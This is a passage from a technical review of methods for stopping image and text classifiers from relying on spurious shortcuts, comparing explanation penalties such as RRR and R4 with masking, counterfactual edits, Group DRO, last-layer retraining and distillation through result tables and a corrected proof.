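| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2× |
| Adversarial + RRR | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0× |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5× |

On Decoy MNIST, RRR and perturbation training each reach about 50% accuracy on their worst digit, while the combination reaches 95% or more. Heo and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients on the decoy with gradients on the digit. In the RRR network, the median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but it was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had suppressed both. In the network trained with interval bounds, the decoy's gradient was 6.7, but only 5% of the digit's. The combination made both the decoy's gradient and its ratio to the digit's small.

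Judging a model by the size of its masked gradient alone can also be misleading. In those figures, interval bounds gave a masked gradient almost 3,000 times larger than RRR did, yet slightly higher worst-digit accuracy.

Adversarial perturbations also worked much better with RRR than with other penalties. Combining them with CDEP reached 64.2% on the worst digit, and with a penalty on integrated gradients, 62.1%. However, Heo and colleagues selected settings for all these methods using validation images with misleading decoys, an advantage that a user without such images would lack.

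RRR and its combination with adversarial perturbations were tested on images of sugar beet leaves with increasingly strong noise added to the background. At the lowest noise level, their worst-group accuracies were almost the same, at 66.1% for RRR and 67.2% for the combination. At the highest level, RRR fell to 34.8% and the combination to 50.8%. This fits the theory well, since a constraint at the training points should work best close to them.

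The gain on ISIC is less certain. Adversarial perturbations plus RRR averaged 70.0% over the two groups without patches, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training. That is better than RRR alone, which lowered this average, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The combined method also missed about 30% of cancers, compared with 20% for ordinary training.

A more direct test replaced the coloured patch in benign images with the image's average colour. This lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with adversarial perturbations, from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for those trained with both interval bounds and RRR. The results varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, and Heo and colleagues give no figure for ordinary training. Still, falls this large suggest that all three kinds of network continued to use the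 patch.

Perturbation training can work on larger pretrained networks. On six classes of Salient ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with both adversarial perturbations and RRR had an accuracy of 94.6% and a relative core sensitivity of 65.0, compared with 88.3% and 52.5 for RRR alone. Adding noise to the irrelevant regions lowered the accuracy of the network trained with both by 0.8 points and that of an ordinary network by 8.9 points.

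Adversarial perturbations also need no explanation method, which is useful when the available explanations are poor. In a small vision transformer on Decoy MNIST, a penalty on attention maps left worst-digit accuracy at 8.1%, the same as ordinary training, while adversarial perturbations raised it to 37.4%.

### R4: keeping the gradient small nearby

R4 stands for "robustly right for the right reasons". For an example x with mask A, Ghitu and colleagues add to the prediction loss

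$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert A\odot\nabla_x f(x+A\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

RRR measures the masked gradient only at the training point itself, where the change ξ to the masked features is 0. R4 searches for the largest masked gradient over all changes ξ of size ε or less. R4 limits how quickly the output can change, while perturbation training checks whether the answer remains right.

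Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation even for simple networks, so Ghitu and colleagues propose a sampled, an adversarial and a certified version. The sampled version tries several random changes and keeps the worst. The adversarial version searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the maximum. The certified version carries intervals through the forward and backward passes to get a range that must contain every gradient in the neighbourhood.

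The formulas for the sampled and certified versions do not match the stated loss. They measure how far the gradient changes from its value at x, not how large it is. If a network adds 2x_s to its output, where x_s is the shortcut, that term's gradient with respect to x_s is 2 everywhere. The stated loss penalizes this gradient, but the sampled and certified formulas do not, because it never changes. The good results on Decoy MNIST suggest that the actual training also penalized the gradient's size.

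Anyone implementing R4 from these formulas can fix the problem by adding the size of the gradient at x, because

$$\max_{x'}\lVert A\odot\nabla f(x')\rVert\le\lVert A\odot\nabla f(x)\rVert+\max_{x'}\lVert A\odot\big(\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\big)\rVert$$

### A gap in the proof, and a simpler bound

Ghitu and colleagues argue that if the masked gradient never exceeds δ in the neighbourhood, changing the masked features by at most ε changes the output by at most

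$$\delta\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\varepsilon\right)$$

The proof wrongly assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For example, the function 0.0001 sin(1000x) has a gradient no larger than 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 100.

The conclusion survives because the proof doesn't need the Hessian. By the mean value theorem, the change in a differentiable output between x and x′ equals the gradient at some point z between them, multiplied by the distance moved:

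$$f(x')-f(x)=\nabla f(z)\cdot(x'-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad |f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta\varepsilon$$

This is simpler and tighter. With ε = 2, it halves the paper's bound from 4δ to 2δ. ReLU networks have corners where the gradient doesn't exist, but the same bound follows from adding up the changes over their linear pieces.

The correction weakens the theoretical case for R4 over perturbation training, so the argument for R4 depends on the experiments. Ghitu and colleagues argue that combining interval bounds with RRR neglects the term δε²/2, but that term is unnecessary. They also compare the methods in a linear model, where their bound for perturbation training gets worse as the number of masked features grows. In a linear model, though, the largest output change within distance ε is exactly ε times the size of the masked weights, regardless of the method or the number of masked features.

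### Results for R4

This table gives Ghitu and colleagues' results for worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs. Their Decoy MNIST has the usual small square in a corner, so its scores are not comparable with those for the half-image decoys. Decoy DERM is their skin-lesion dataset with patches added in the corners.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Sugar beet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
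| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| RRR | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| R4, sampled | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

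The certified version did best on both decoy datasets. On Decoy MNIST it worked without weight decay, as one would hope from a constraint that covers a whole region.

The sugar beet results are much less reliable. The certified version beat RRR by 17.5 points, but RRR's standard deviation was 20.6, and the sampled version's was 29.2. Heo and colleagues reported 80.1% for interval bounds plus RRR on these leaves, so R4's lead over the best earlier method may be only about 2 points.

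The sampled version's result on ISIC is more encouraging because average accuracy over the three groups rose too, from 82.0% with ordinary training to 87.3%. The network must have averaged at least 81% on cancers and patch-free benign lesions, even if it classified every patched image correctly. Ordinary training would have averaged about 75% on those two groups if its accuracy on patched images was close to the 96.5% in Heo's experiment. A shift in the threshold for reporting cancer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

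A closer approximation to the maximum did not always work better. The sampled version, the crudest of the three, did best on ISIC and worst on the leaves. Ghitu and colleagues tried penalizing gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, but this didn't help much. Its worst-group accuracy was within 3 points of RRR's on all four datasets. An average can be small even when a few points have large gradients, and gradients in opposite directions cancel.

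### Decoy IMDB

Ghitu and colleagues also tested R4 on text. Their Decoy IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Each test review has one of the two words, chosen at random, in a random position.

| Training of BERT | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
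|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| RRR | 71.4% | 64.7% ± 19.7 |
| R4, sampled | 78.2% | 74.0% ± 5.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 86.8% | 83.0% ± 12.3 |

With ordinary training, BERT did no better than guessing. The paper does not define the groups. If they combine the label with the planted word, 0.1% means BERT followed the planted word almost perfectly. If they are just the two labels, BERT gave nearly every review the same label.

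A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so the text versions swap words instead. The sampled version takes a list of known misleading words and replaces any that appear in the review with random others from the list. The adversarial version goes through the misleading words in the review one at a time and picks the replacement with the largest gradient. Both then penalize the gradients with respect to the words' embeddings.

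Swapping words tests the network on real alternatives, but the mean value argument no longer applies, because the penalty doesn't cover the points between one word's embedding and another's. Comparing the network's outputs before and after each swap would check directly for a difference. Deleting the two planted words would be an even simpler test, but the experiment doesn't include it.

### Costs and large networks

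For each example, Ghitu and colleagues count k forward and backward passes for k random samples, 2k for k adversarial steps, and 2 for the certified version. With k = 10, the counts are 10, 20 and 2. Interval arithmetic can make each pass require up to four times as much computation. The counts also exclude the further differentiation needed to update the parameters.

The certified version therefore takes little compute, but it is hard to use on large networks because the intervals become too wide to be informative. Ghitu and colleagues did not run it on ResNet-18 or BERT. Even with small networks, worst-group accuracy fell quickly when they added layers to the network they had tuned or removed layers from it, while the certified limit on gradient changes stayed close to zero. A network that responds to very little in its input can easily satisfy such a limit, so a good certificate does not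 indicate whether the network has learned the core features.

The uncertified versions are the practical choice for networks the size of ResNet-18. On Salient ImageNet, the sampled version's relative core sensitivity was 62.4, about 6 points below the adversarial version's but well above RRR's. With limited computing power, the uncertified versions have to use fewer samples or steps, which makes them more likely to miss a steep region.

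### How far the neighbourhood has to reach

All these methods leave the network unconstrained outside the chosen radius. In the earlier example of two hospitals coded as −1 and 1, a radius of 0.5 around a patient at −1 reaches only to −0.5. The steep tanh step has a gradient of 0.005 there, so R4 would hardly penalize it, although switching hospitals moves the logit by 6. To guarantee that switching hospitals has little effect on this patient's prediction, the radius has to be 2, the full distance between the two values.

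For images, the required radius also depends on how one measures distance. Turning a black 4-by-4 square white changes each pixel by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Euclidean distance is √16, or 4. Turning half of an MNIST image from black to white gives a distance of almost 20. A radius that is large for one pixel can therefore be very small for a large mask.

The accuracy of the adversarial method in Heo and colleagues depends heavily on the radius. On their Decoy MNIST, a radius of 0.1 gave a worst-digit accuracy of 13.6%, barely better than ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 40.1% at a radius of 1 and 52.8% at 2, then fell to 42.6% at 5. Adding RRR allowed a smaller radius to work, raising accuracy to 91.3% at a radius of 1, but only to 30.0% at 0.1.

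## Choosing between penalties and other remedies

Explanation penalties are one of several ways to stop a model from relying on a known shortcut. Developers can also hide the shortcut from the model, add training examples that contradict it, give more weight to contradicting examples they already have, or train a second model on clean data and have the first one imitate it. The choice depends mostly on whether they have masks, a way to edit the shortcut, labels for which examples contain it, or some examples without it.

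### Hiding the shortcut

The simplest remedy is to delete the shortcut from the data. This is enough when the shortcut has its own column or channel and can also be deleted from every future input. Deleting the four flower columns would fix Iris-Cancer, with no λ to tune.

With photographs, the difficulty is that future images need masks too. A linear model shows why. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, the shortcut always equals y in the training data, and the core feature equals y plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Minimizing the average squared error gives these weights:

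| Training data | Core weight | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut set to 0 in every example | 0.67 | Undetermined |
| Originals plus copies with the shortcut set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Originals plus copies with a random shortcut | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Random shortcut in every example | 0.67 | 0 |

If masking sets the shortcut to 0 in every training example, the shortcut's weight never affects the loss, so without weight decay it keeps its initial value. This is harmless if test images are masked too, but on unmasked images the weight affects the predictions. Keeping the original images in the training set doesn't help, because using the shortcut still lowers the loss on them. Giving every example a random shortcut value drives the weight to zero, so the model needs no masks at test time.

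In tests by Dembinsky and colleagues, the most successful method was to add copies of the images that showed only the clothing, which resembles the third row. It worked best when the clue was a square in the corner or a strongly predictive background, and less well when the clue was a tint. Their two gradient penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average but did little to improve accuracy. Combining the penalties with the masked copies did not reliably produce the sum of their benefits, though the researchers did not tune the combination separately.

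Blanking out a shortcut can also create a new one. If a program replaces every coloured patch in ISIC with a grey rectangle, the rectangle then indicates a benign lesion just as well as the patch did. One solution is to put the same rectangle on a similar share of the malignant images.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the label, since a boot-shaped hole shows that the image contained a boot. To avoid this, Dembinsky and colleagues covered the clothing with a circle when they trained a network to be uncertain about images without the clothing. RRR doesn't alter the images, so it avoids both problems.

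### Adding edited examples

Counterfactual data are copies of training examples, edited to change either the shortcut but not the label, or the evidence and the label with it but nothing else.

Teso and Kersting (2019) used the first kind to turn feedback on explanations into training data. Their randomized copies are the "extra training images" in Friedrich's comparison. Training on these copies nearly matched RRR on the decoy images but needed more masks, and more complete ones, than RRR did.

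*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) used the second kind. People rewrote film reviews with as few changes as possible to reverse the sentiment. Both versions of a review share the film's genre and the director's name, so these details can't predict which version is positive.

The weakness of this approach is that the edits may not cover all the relevant features. If the editors mostly swap adjectives, a classifier learns to rely on adjectives. Other evidence of sentiment, such as irony, may stay in both versions and so look irrelevant. Joshi and He (2022) raised this concern about counterfactual data for text.

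Software can now make such edits automatically, but it sometimes changes the evidence by mistake. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out how many mistakes a simple classifier can tolerate. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label with probability p, and one shortcut that the edits don't change agrees with it with probability ρ. If the two are independent given the label, the classifier gets every group right as long as the share of bad edits stays below

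$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is under 6%. If the edits randomize every shortcut, ρ becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. Unequal class sizes lower the limit.

Alavi found similar fragility in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% when the edits randomized only the backgrounds, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other class without changing the label.

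### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Other methods use examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds to test one of these, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). It divides the training data into groups by label and shortcut, and minimizes the average loss of the worst group instead of the average over all examples:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

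Here n_g is the number of examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. A large network can still memorize a small group without learning the core feature, so Group DRO needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) proposes a method that needs less computation: train a network normally, then retrain only its last layer on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group. This relies on the earlier layers having learned the core feature, which is more likely in a pretrained network. When Alavi retrained only the last layer on edited images, a pretrained network reached 95.7% on the worst group of the bird photographs. A network trained from scratch on a different task, with four shortcuts, reached only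 19.0%.

The table gives Alavi's worst-group accuracies on three benchmarks. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Automatically generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
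| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

Exact edits did best, but they were possible only because these benchmarks consist of separate pieces that a program can recombine. Automatically generated edits are a more realistic option, but they did worse than both group methods. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits switched the background as intended. On CelebA, the generated edits didn't help. Group labels, which don't require anyone to separate gender from the rest of a face, roughly doubled worst-group accuracy there.

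### When no example contradicts the shortcut

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested these methods with very few contradicting examples. Most of their training sets have 800 images. In the version where the shortcut is equally predictive of both classes, the groups are:

| | Shortcut absent | Shortcut present |
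|---|---|---|
| Class A | 392 | 8 |
| Class B | 8 | 392 |

A model that predicts class B whenever the shortcut is present gets 98% of these images right but misclassifies the 16 images in the two small groups. Group DRO can give those 16 images as much weight as the other 784, and last-layer retraining can use a balanced set of 32 images.

If the two small groups are empty, neither method can work. The shortcut rule is then right in every remaining group, so its worst-group loss can be as low as the correct rule's, and nobody can build a balanced set. Methods that give extra weight to misclassified examples fail for the same reason. A mask can still help because its information doesn't come from the labels. If the shortcut occupies known pixels, a model that relies on them usually has large gradients there, and RRR can penalize those gradients in all 800 images. *Use Perturbations when Learning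 from Explanations* therefore calls its comparison with Group DRO unfair to Group DRO, which uses only group labels.

Groups also become tiny when there are several shortcuts. One of Alavi's experiments had 8,000 training images and four shortcuts, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. If they vary independently, the expected number of images that contradict all four is

$$8000\times 0.05^4 = 0.05$$

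Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% in this experiment and last-layer retraining 43.6%, while randomizing all four shortcuts gave 70.9%.

Delzer and Bender's study is also one of the few direct comparisons that include a gradient penalty. They compared RR-ClArC, a penalty that acts on a direction in a hidden layer, with the two group methods and with counterfactual knowledge distillation. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its answer. An expert then checks whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label.

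The table gives average accuracy over the four groups.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Direction penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
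| Camelyon17 medical images; hospital colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles; shortcut already in the data | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The direction penalty beat both group methods on the first four tasks. But last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage on those tasks because it had only 32 images, all of which the network had already trained on. It beat the penalty on Follicles, where it had 372 images. In another version of Camelyon17, where the shortcut was predictive in only one class, last-layer retraining raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%, while neither the penalty nor the counterfactuals helped.

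The counterfactual results probably overstate how well that method works. The "expert" was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods never received, and Bender helped to develop the method. It also took the most computation. For the first four tasks, the validation sets contained only two images from each small group, far too few to choose settings reliably for any of the methods that needed group labels.

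Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering attribution maps. On four of their nine training sets, the clusters were too poor to use.

### Suppressing one shortcut of several

Li, Evtimov and colleagues created UrbanCars and reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that mitigating one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. Alavi shows how this reliance can seem to increase even if the model gives the other shortcut no more weight than before.

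Suppose the core feature adds 2 to the score for the correct class. The background adds 2 when it agrees with the label and subtracts 2 when it doesn't, and a watermark adds or subtracts 3 in the same way. If only the watermark is misleading, the score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the model is right. Removing the model's reliance on the background lowers the score to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark.

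When both shortcuts are misleading, the score improves from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this kind of linear model, removing a shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can reduce accuracy for other groups.

Results on the bird photographs followed the same pattern. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when Alavi randomized only the background, to 85.8% with only the watermark randomized, and to 98.2% with both randomized.

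Any remedy aimed at a single shortcut can make a model rely more on another. This includes explanation penalties, blanking, edits, and group methods whose groups leave out the other shortcut. On UrbanCars, retraining with extra weight on misclassified examples removed the accuracy drop caused by misleading backgrounds but increased the drop caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points. A mask over everything outside the main object carries less of this risk.

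### Shrinking a shortcut or eliminating it

Group DRO is one of a family of methods that look for features whose relationship with the label is stable across data sources. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) explains why some of these methods eliminate a model's reliance on a shortcut while others only reduce it.

They analyse a small model in which a feature's weight is the product of two parameters, wθ, as in a network with two layers. Let a be the strength of the feature's association with the label, μ the weight decay, and γ the feature's instability across sources. One kind of method penalizes w² with strength λ₁, and another penalizes (wθ)² with strength λ₂. If the feature has a variance of 1, training ends with a weight of size

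$$|w\theta| = \frac{\max\left(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_1\gamma)}\right)}{1+\lambda_2\gamma}$$

With a = 1, μ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.9 without either penalty. Setting λ₁ to 9.9 reduces it to exactly zero, while the same value of λ₂ reduces it only to 0.08, and no finite λ₂ eliminates it. Group DRO does not clearly belong to either kind. Wang and colleagues predict that it suppresses shortcuts at first but may leave some reliance on them however strong it is, and their simulation results are consistent with this.

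They don't discuss RRR, but the formula is easy to apply to it. The input gradient in this model is wθ, so the squared penalty is of the second kind and only shrinks the weight. The important difference is that RRR uses a person's mask in place of γ, while a method that compares sources has to estimate γ from the data. If the shortcut works equally well in every source, γ is zero and that method's penalty disappears.

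### Learning from a model trained on clean data

A developer who has a small set of examples without the shortcut can use it to train a "teacher" network, as in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025). A "student" network then trains on the larger, biased dataset. Small classifiers attached to the layers of both networks predict the diagnosis, and the student's loss penalizes differences from the teacher's predictions at each layer.

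In one experiment, a student model was trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers added a square in a fixed position to its training images, and the square always indicated the diagnosis. The teacher was trained on 20% of the data, without squares. On test images where the squares were uninformative, the student reached an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.533 for ordinary training and 0.755 for training entirely on clean images. Matching only the teacher's final predictions gave 0.640, so matching its earlier layers was important.

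The method also worked when the shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, which no mask could separate from the evidence. On skin lesion images with this noise, it reached an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.521 for ordinary training. A teacher trained on 5% of the data, or 56 skin images, still reduced reliance on the shortcuts considerably.

When the square agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the X-rays, Boland and colleagues could also test Group DRO. The gap in detection rates between patients for whom the square matched the diagnosis and patients for whom it didn't was 0.98 with Group DRO, 0.91 with ordinary training and 0.09 with the teacher. But Group DRO was trained without clean images and with standard settings, so a fairer test would be to fine-tune an ordinary network on the teacher's images.

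Most of the shortcuts in these experiments were artificial, so finding images without them was easy. In a real hospital, someone has to know what the shortcut is, or have data from a source that lacks it. Even then, the two sources may share other shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues warned, and a teacher trained on the supposedly clean data could pass those on.

### Which remedy to try first

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that methods for correcting a trained model without retraining it are useful when the full training data are no longer available. The table assumes that retraining is possible.

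| Situation | Try first | Role of an explanation penalty | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut visible and separable from the evidence | Delete it, if every future input can go through the same step. Otherwise randomize it in every training example. | Use RRR if a realistic replacement is hard to make, preferably together with training on altered masked features. | The fill or outline reveals the label, or the model relies on another shortcut. |
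| Shortcut overlaps the core feature | Remove it with a simple conversion, such as greyscale. If that is impossible, use group labels or careful edits. | Penalize a direction in a hidden layer. A pixel mask would suppress the evidence too. | The edits or the direction also affect the evidence. |
| Groups labelled | Retrain the last layer of a pretrained network, or use Group DRO if the network has not learned the core feature. | Add a penalty if the groups that contradict the shortcut are empty or very small. | The network memorizes the small groups, or the labels omit a second shortcut. |
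| Shortcut unknown | Test on data from other sources and study the errors. A teacher can help if there is a trustworthy clean dataset. | Find-another-explanation can suggest what to mask, but an expert has to judge the results. | The other sources share the shortcut. |

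## Checking that the masks caused the improvement

Marking images takes time, so it is worth checking whether the resulting masks helped. An explanation penalty can raise test accuracy regardless of which pixels it covers. Penalizing the gradient in one region can make a network less sensitive everywhere, because the same weights process many parts of the image. The penalty also makes the training labels harder to fit, which can weaken a shortcut the network would otherwise learn quickly. Researchers separate these effects from the effect of the masks by repeating the training with masks that contain no useful information.

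### Arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST

Friedrich and colleagues ran this control with masks of 5 by 3 pixels, almost the same size as the 16-pixel squares. They placed them in the middle of the top or bottom edge, where the masks touched neither the digit nor the grey square. They also tried empty masks. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from the 78.9% reached by ordinary training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

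| Method | Correct masks | Arbitrary masks | Empty masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 ± 1.2 | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 ± 1.8 | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 |
| RBR | +20.2 ± 1.2 | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 |
| CDEP | +18.2 ± 1.8 | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 |
| HINT | +17.7 ± 1.5 | +4.1 ± 9.0 | −0.4 ± 6.3 |
| Extra training images | +20.0 ± 1.3 | +0.3 ± 3.0 | +0.2 ± 1.3 |

RRR needed the correct masks, since its gain with arbitrary ones was small and well within the variation between runs. CDEP got most of its gain even with arbitrary masks. On the clothing images, CDEP gained 18.4 points with correct masks and 12.2 with arbitrary ones, while RRR gained 31.1 and 1.4. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this sanity check but don't identify the cause. They had set CDEP's λ to 1,000,000, so the penalty may have restrained the whole network regardless of where the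 mask was.

They also report that CDEP improves accuracy with empty masks. That evidence is weak, because the 3.5-point gain is smaller than its standard deviation.

The average accuracy for RBR is misleading. Two runs at 10%, the level expected from guessing, and three at 88% would give the same average and roughly the same spread. Some runs probably collapsed while others did well, so the result mainly reflects unstable training.

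### Weight decay without masks

Removing masks from Decoy MNIST had hardly affected RRR when weight decay stayed the same, so Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of masked examples and the strength of weight decay separately. They tested RRR, interval bounds, RRR combined with interval bounds, and the adversarial version of R4. For all four, worst-group accuracy did not change with the share of masked examples, but it fell as weight decay moved away from its tuned value. The drop was smaller for R4.

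By contrast, weight decay made little difference to the certified version of R4, whose accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks at all. This shows that the comparison included zero masks, and Ghitu and colleagues describe no such collapse for the other four methods. With zero masks, RRR is ordinary training with weight decay, so the result implies that weight decay alone could have matched RRR.

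In the main comparison, worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose from 22.4% with ordinary training to 85.4% with RRR. But the ordinary network had no weight decay, so much of the 63-point gain may have come from weight decay rather than the masks.

Weight decay could plausibly have this effect, because a network needs large weights to tell similar shades of grey apart but can recognise a digit's shape using small weights on many pixels. But this doesn't explain Friedrich's results, where RRR with empty masks was no better than ordinary training. The two groups used different networks and settings, so each experiment needs its own weight-decay control.

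The pattern was weaker on Decoy DERM, the skin-lesion task. Most methods lost a little accuracy as the share of masks fell, so the masks contributed something. Ghitu and colleagues also conclude that weight decay plays a large role for RRR on this task, but their reason, that RRR's accuracy varied little with either setting, doesn't support this.

### Questions about images

The best-known negative result concerns HINT, which rewards a network for using the image regions that people used to answer a question. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested it alongside Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (visual question answering). SCR penalizes a network when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

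They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Their ordinary network scored 40.1% on the test questions. They then trained the network with human importance scores, with the same scores reversed so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and with random scores.

| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
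| Human, reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed for each image | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The reversed scores are an especially severe control because they reward the network for using the wrong regions. Yet all versions improved accuracy by 8 or 9 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. For each method, the networks trained on the other scores got the same questions right and wrong as the network trained on human scores about 90% of the time.

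Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods work by making the network forget the usual answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR, using human importance scores. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test their explanation, they replaced the importance scores with a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%.

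The human scores had some effect on which regions the network used. With HINT, the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant ones for 29.8% of the correct answers, a higher share than with the other scores. The better explanations did not measurably improve the answers.

### The reply from VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that human annotations can help on this kind of task. Their method adds four terms to the usual loss:

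- **Sufficiency:** the network should answer correctly from the important regions alone.
- **Uncertainty:** it should be unsure when it receives only the unimportant regions.
- **Alignment:** its input gradients should match the human importance scores.
- **Invariance:** its input gradients should be small for unimportant regions, much as in RRR.

They tested the method on three datasets where the usual answers again differed between training and testing. On all three, the network did worse with random annotations than with ordinary training.

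| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no annotations | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, human or exact annotations | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Hiding random regions, shown in the second row, needs no annotations, yet it achieved about a third of the improvement on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points there, but HINT and SCR did not beat it.

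Ying and colleagues also tested the four terms of VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI by giving one term at a time random annotations and the other three correct ones. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the sufficiency term had random annotations, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. It was 44.2% when the invariance term, the one most similar to RRR, had random annotations. The human annotations therefore mattered to VisFIS as a whole, but the invariance term apparently did not need them. The other terms may already have supplied the same information, so this doesn't show that a gradient penalty used alone would do equally well with random masks.

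Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, raise a different objection to the negative results. The features that represent an image in these experiments often lack the information needed to answer the question, so a human score can direct the network to a region whose features don't contain the answer. They found that grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. A method can therefore fail the comparison with random masks because its inputs are poor.

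### Better attribution maps without better generalization

If masks improve generalization by moving a network's attention to the right region, networks with better attribution maps should also generalize better. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction on one synthetic task and two medical ones.

In the synthetic task, a network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. In training, the position of a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the class, and in testing each position indicated the opposite class. The first medical task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the positive cases came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The second medical task was to detect pneumonia, with the same kind of reversal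 between X-rays taken from the front and from the back.
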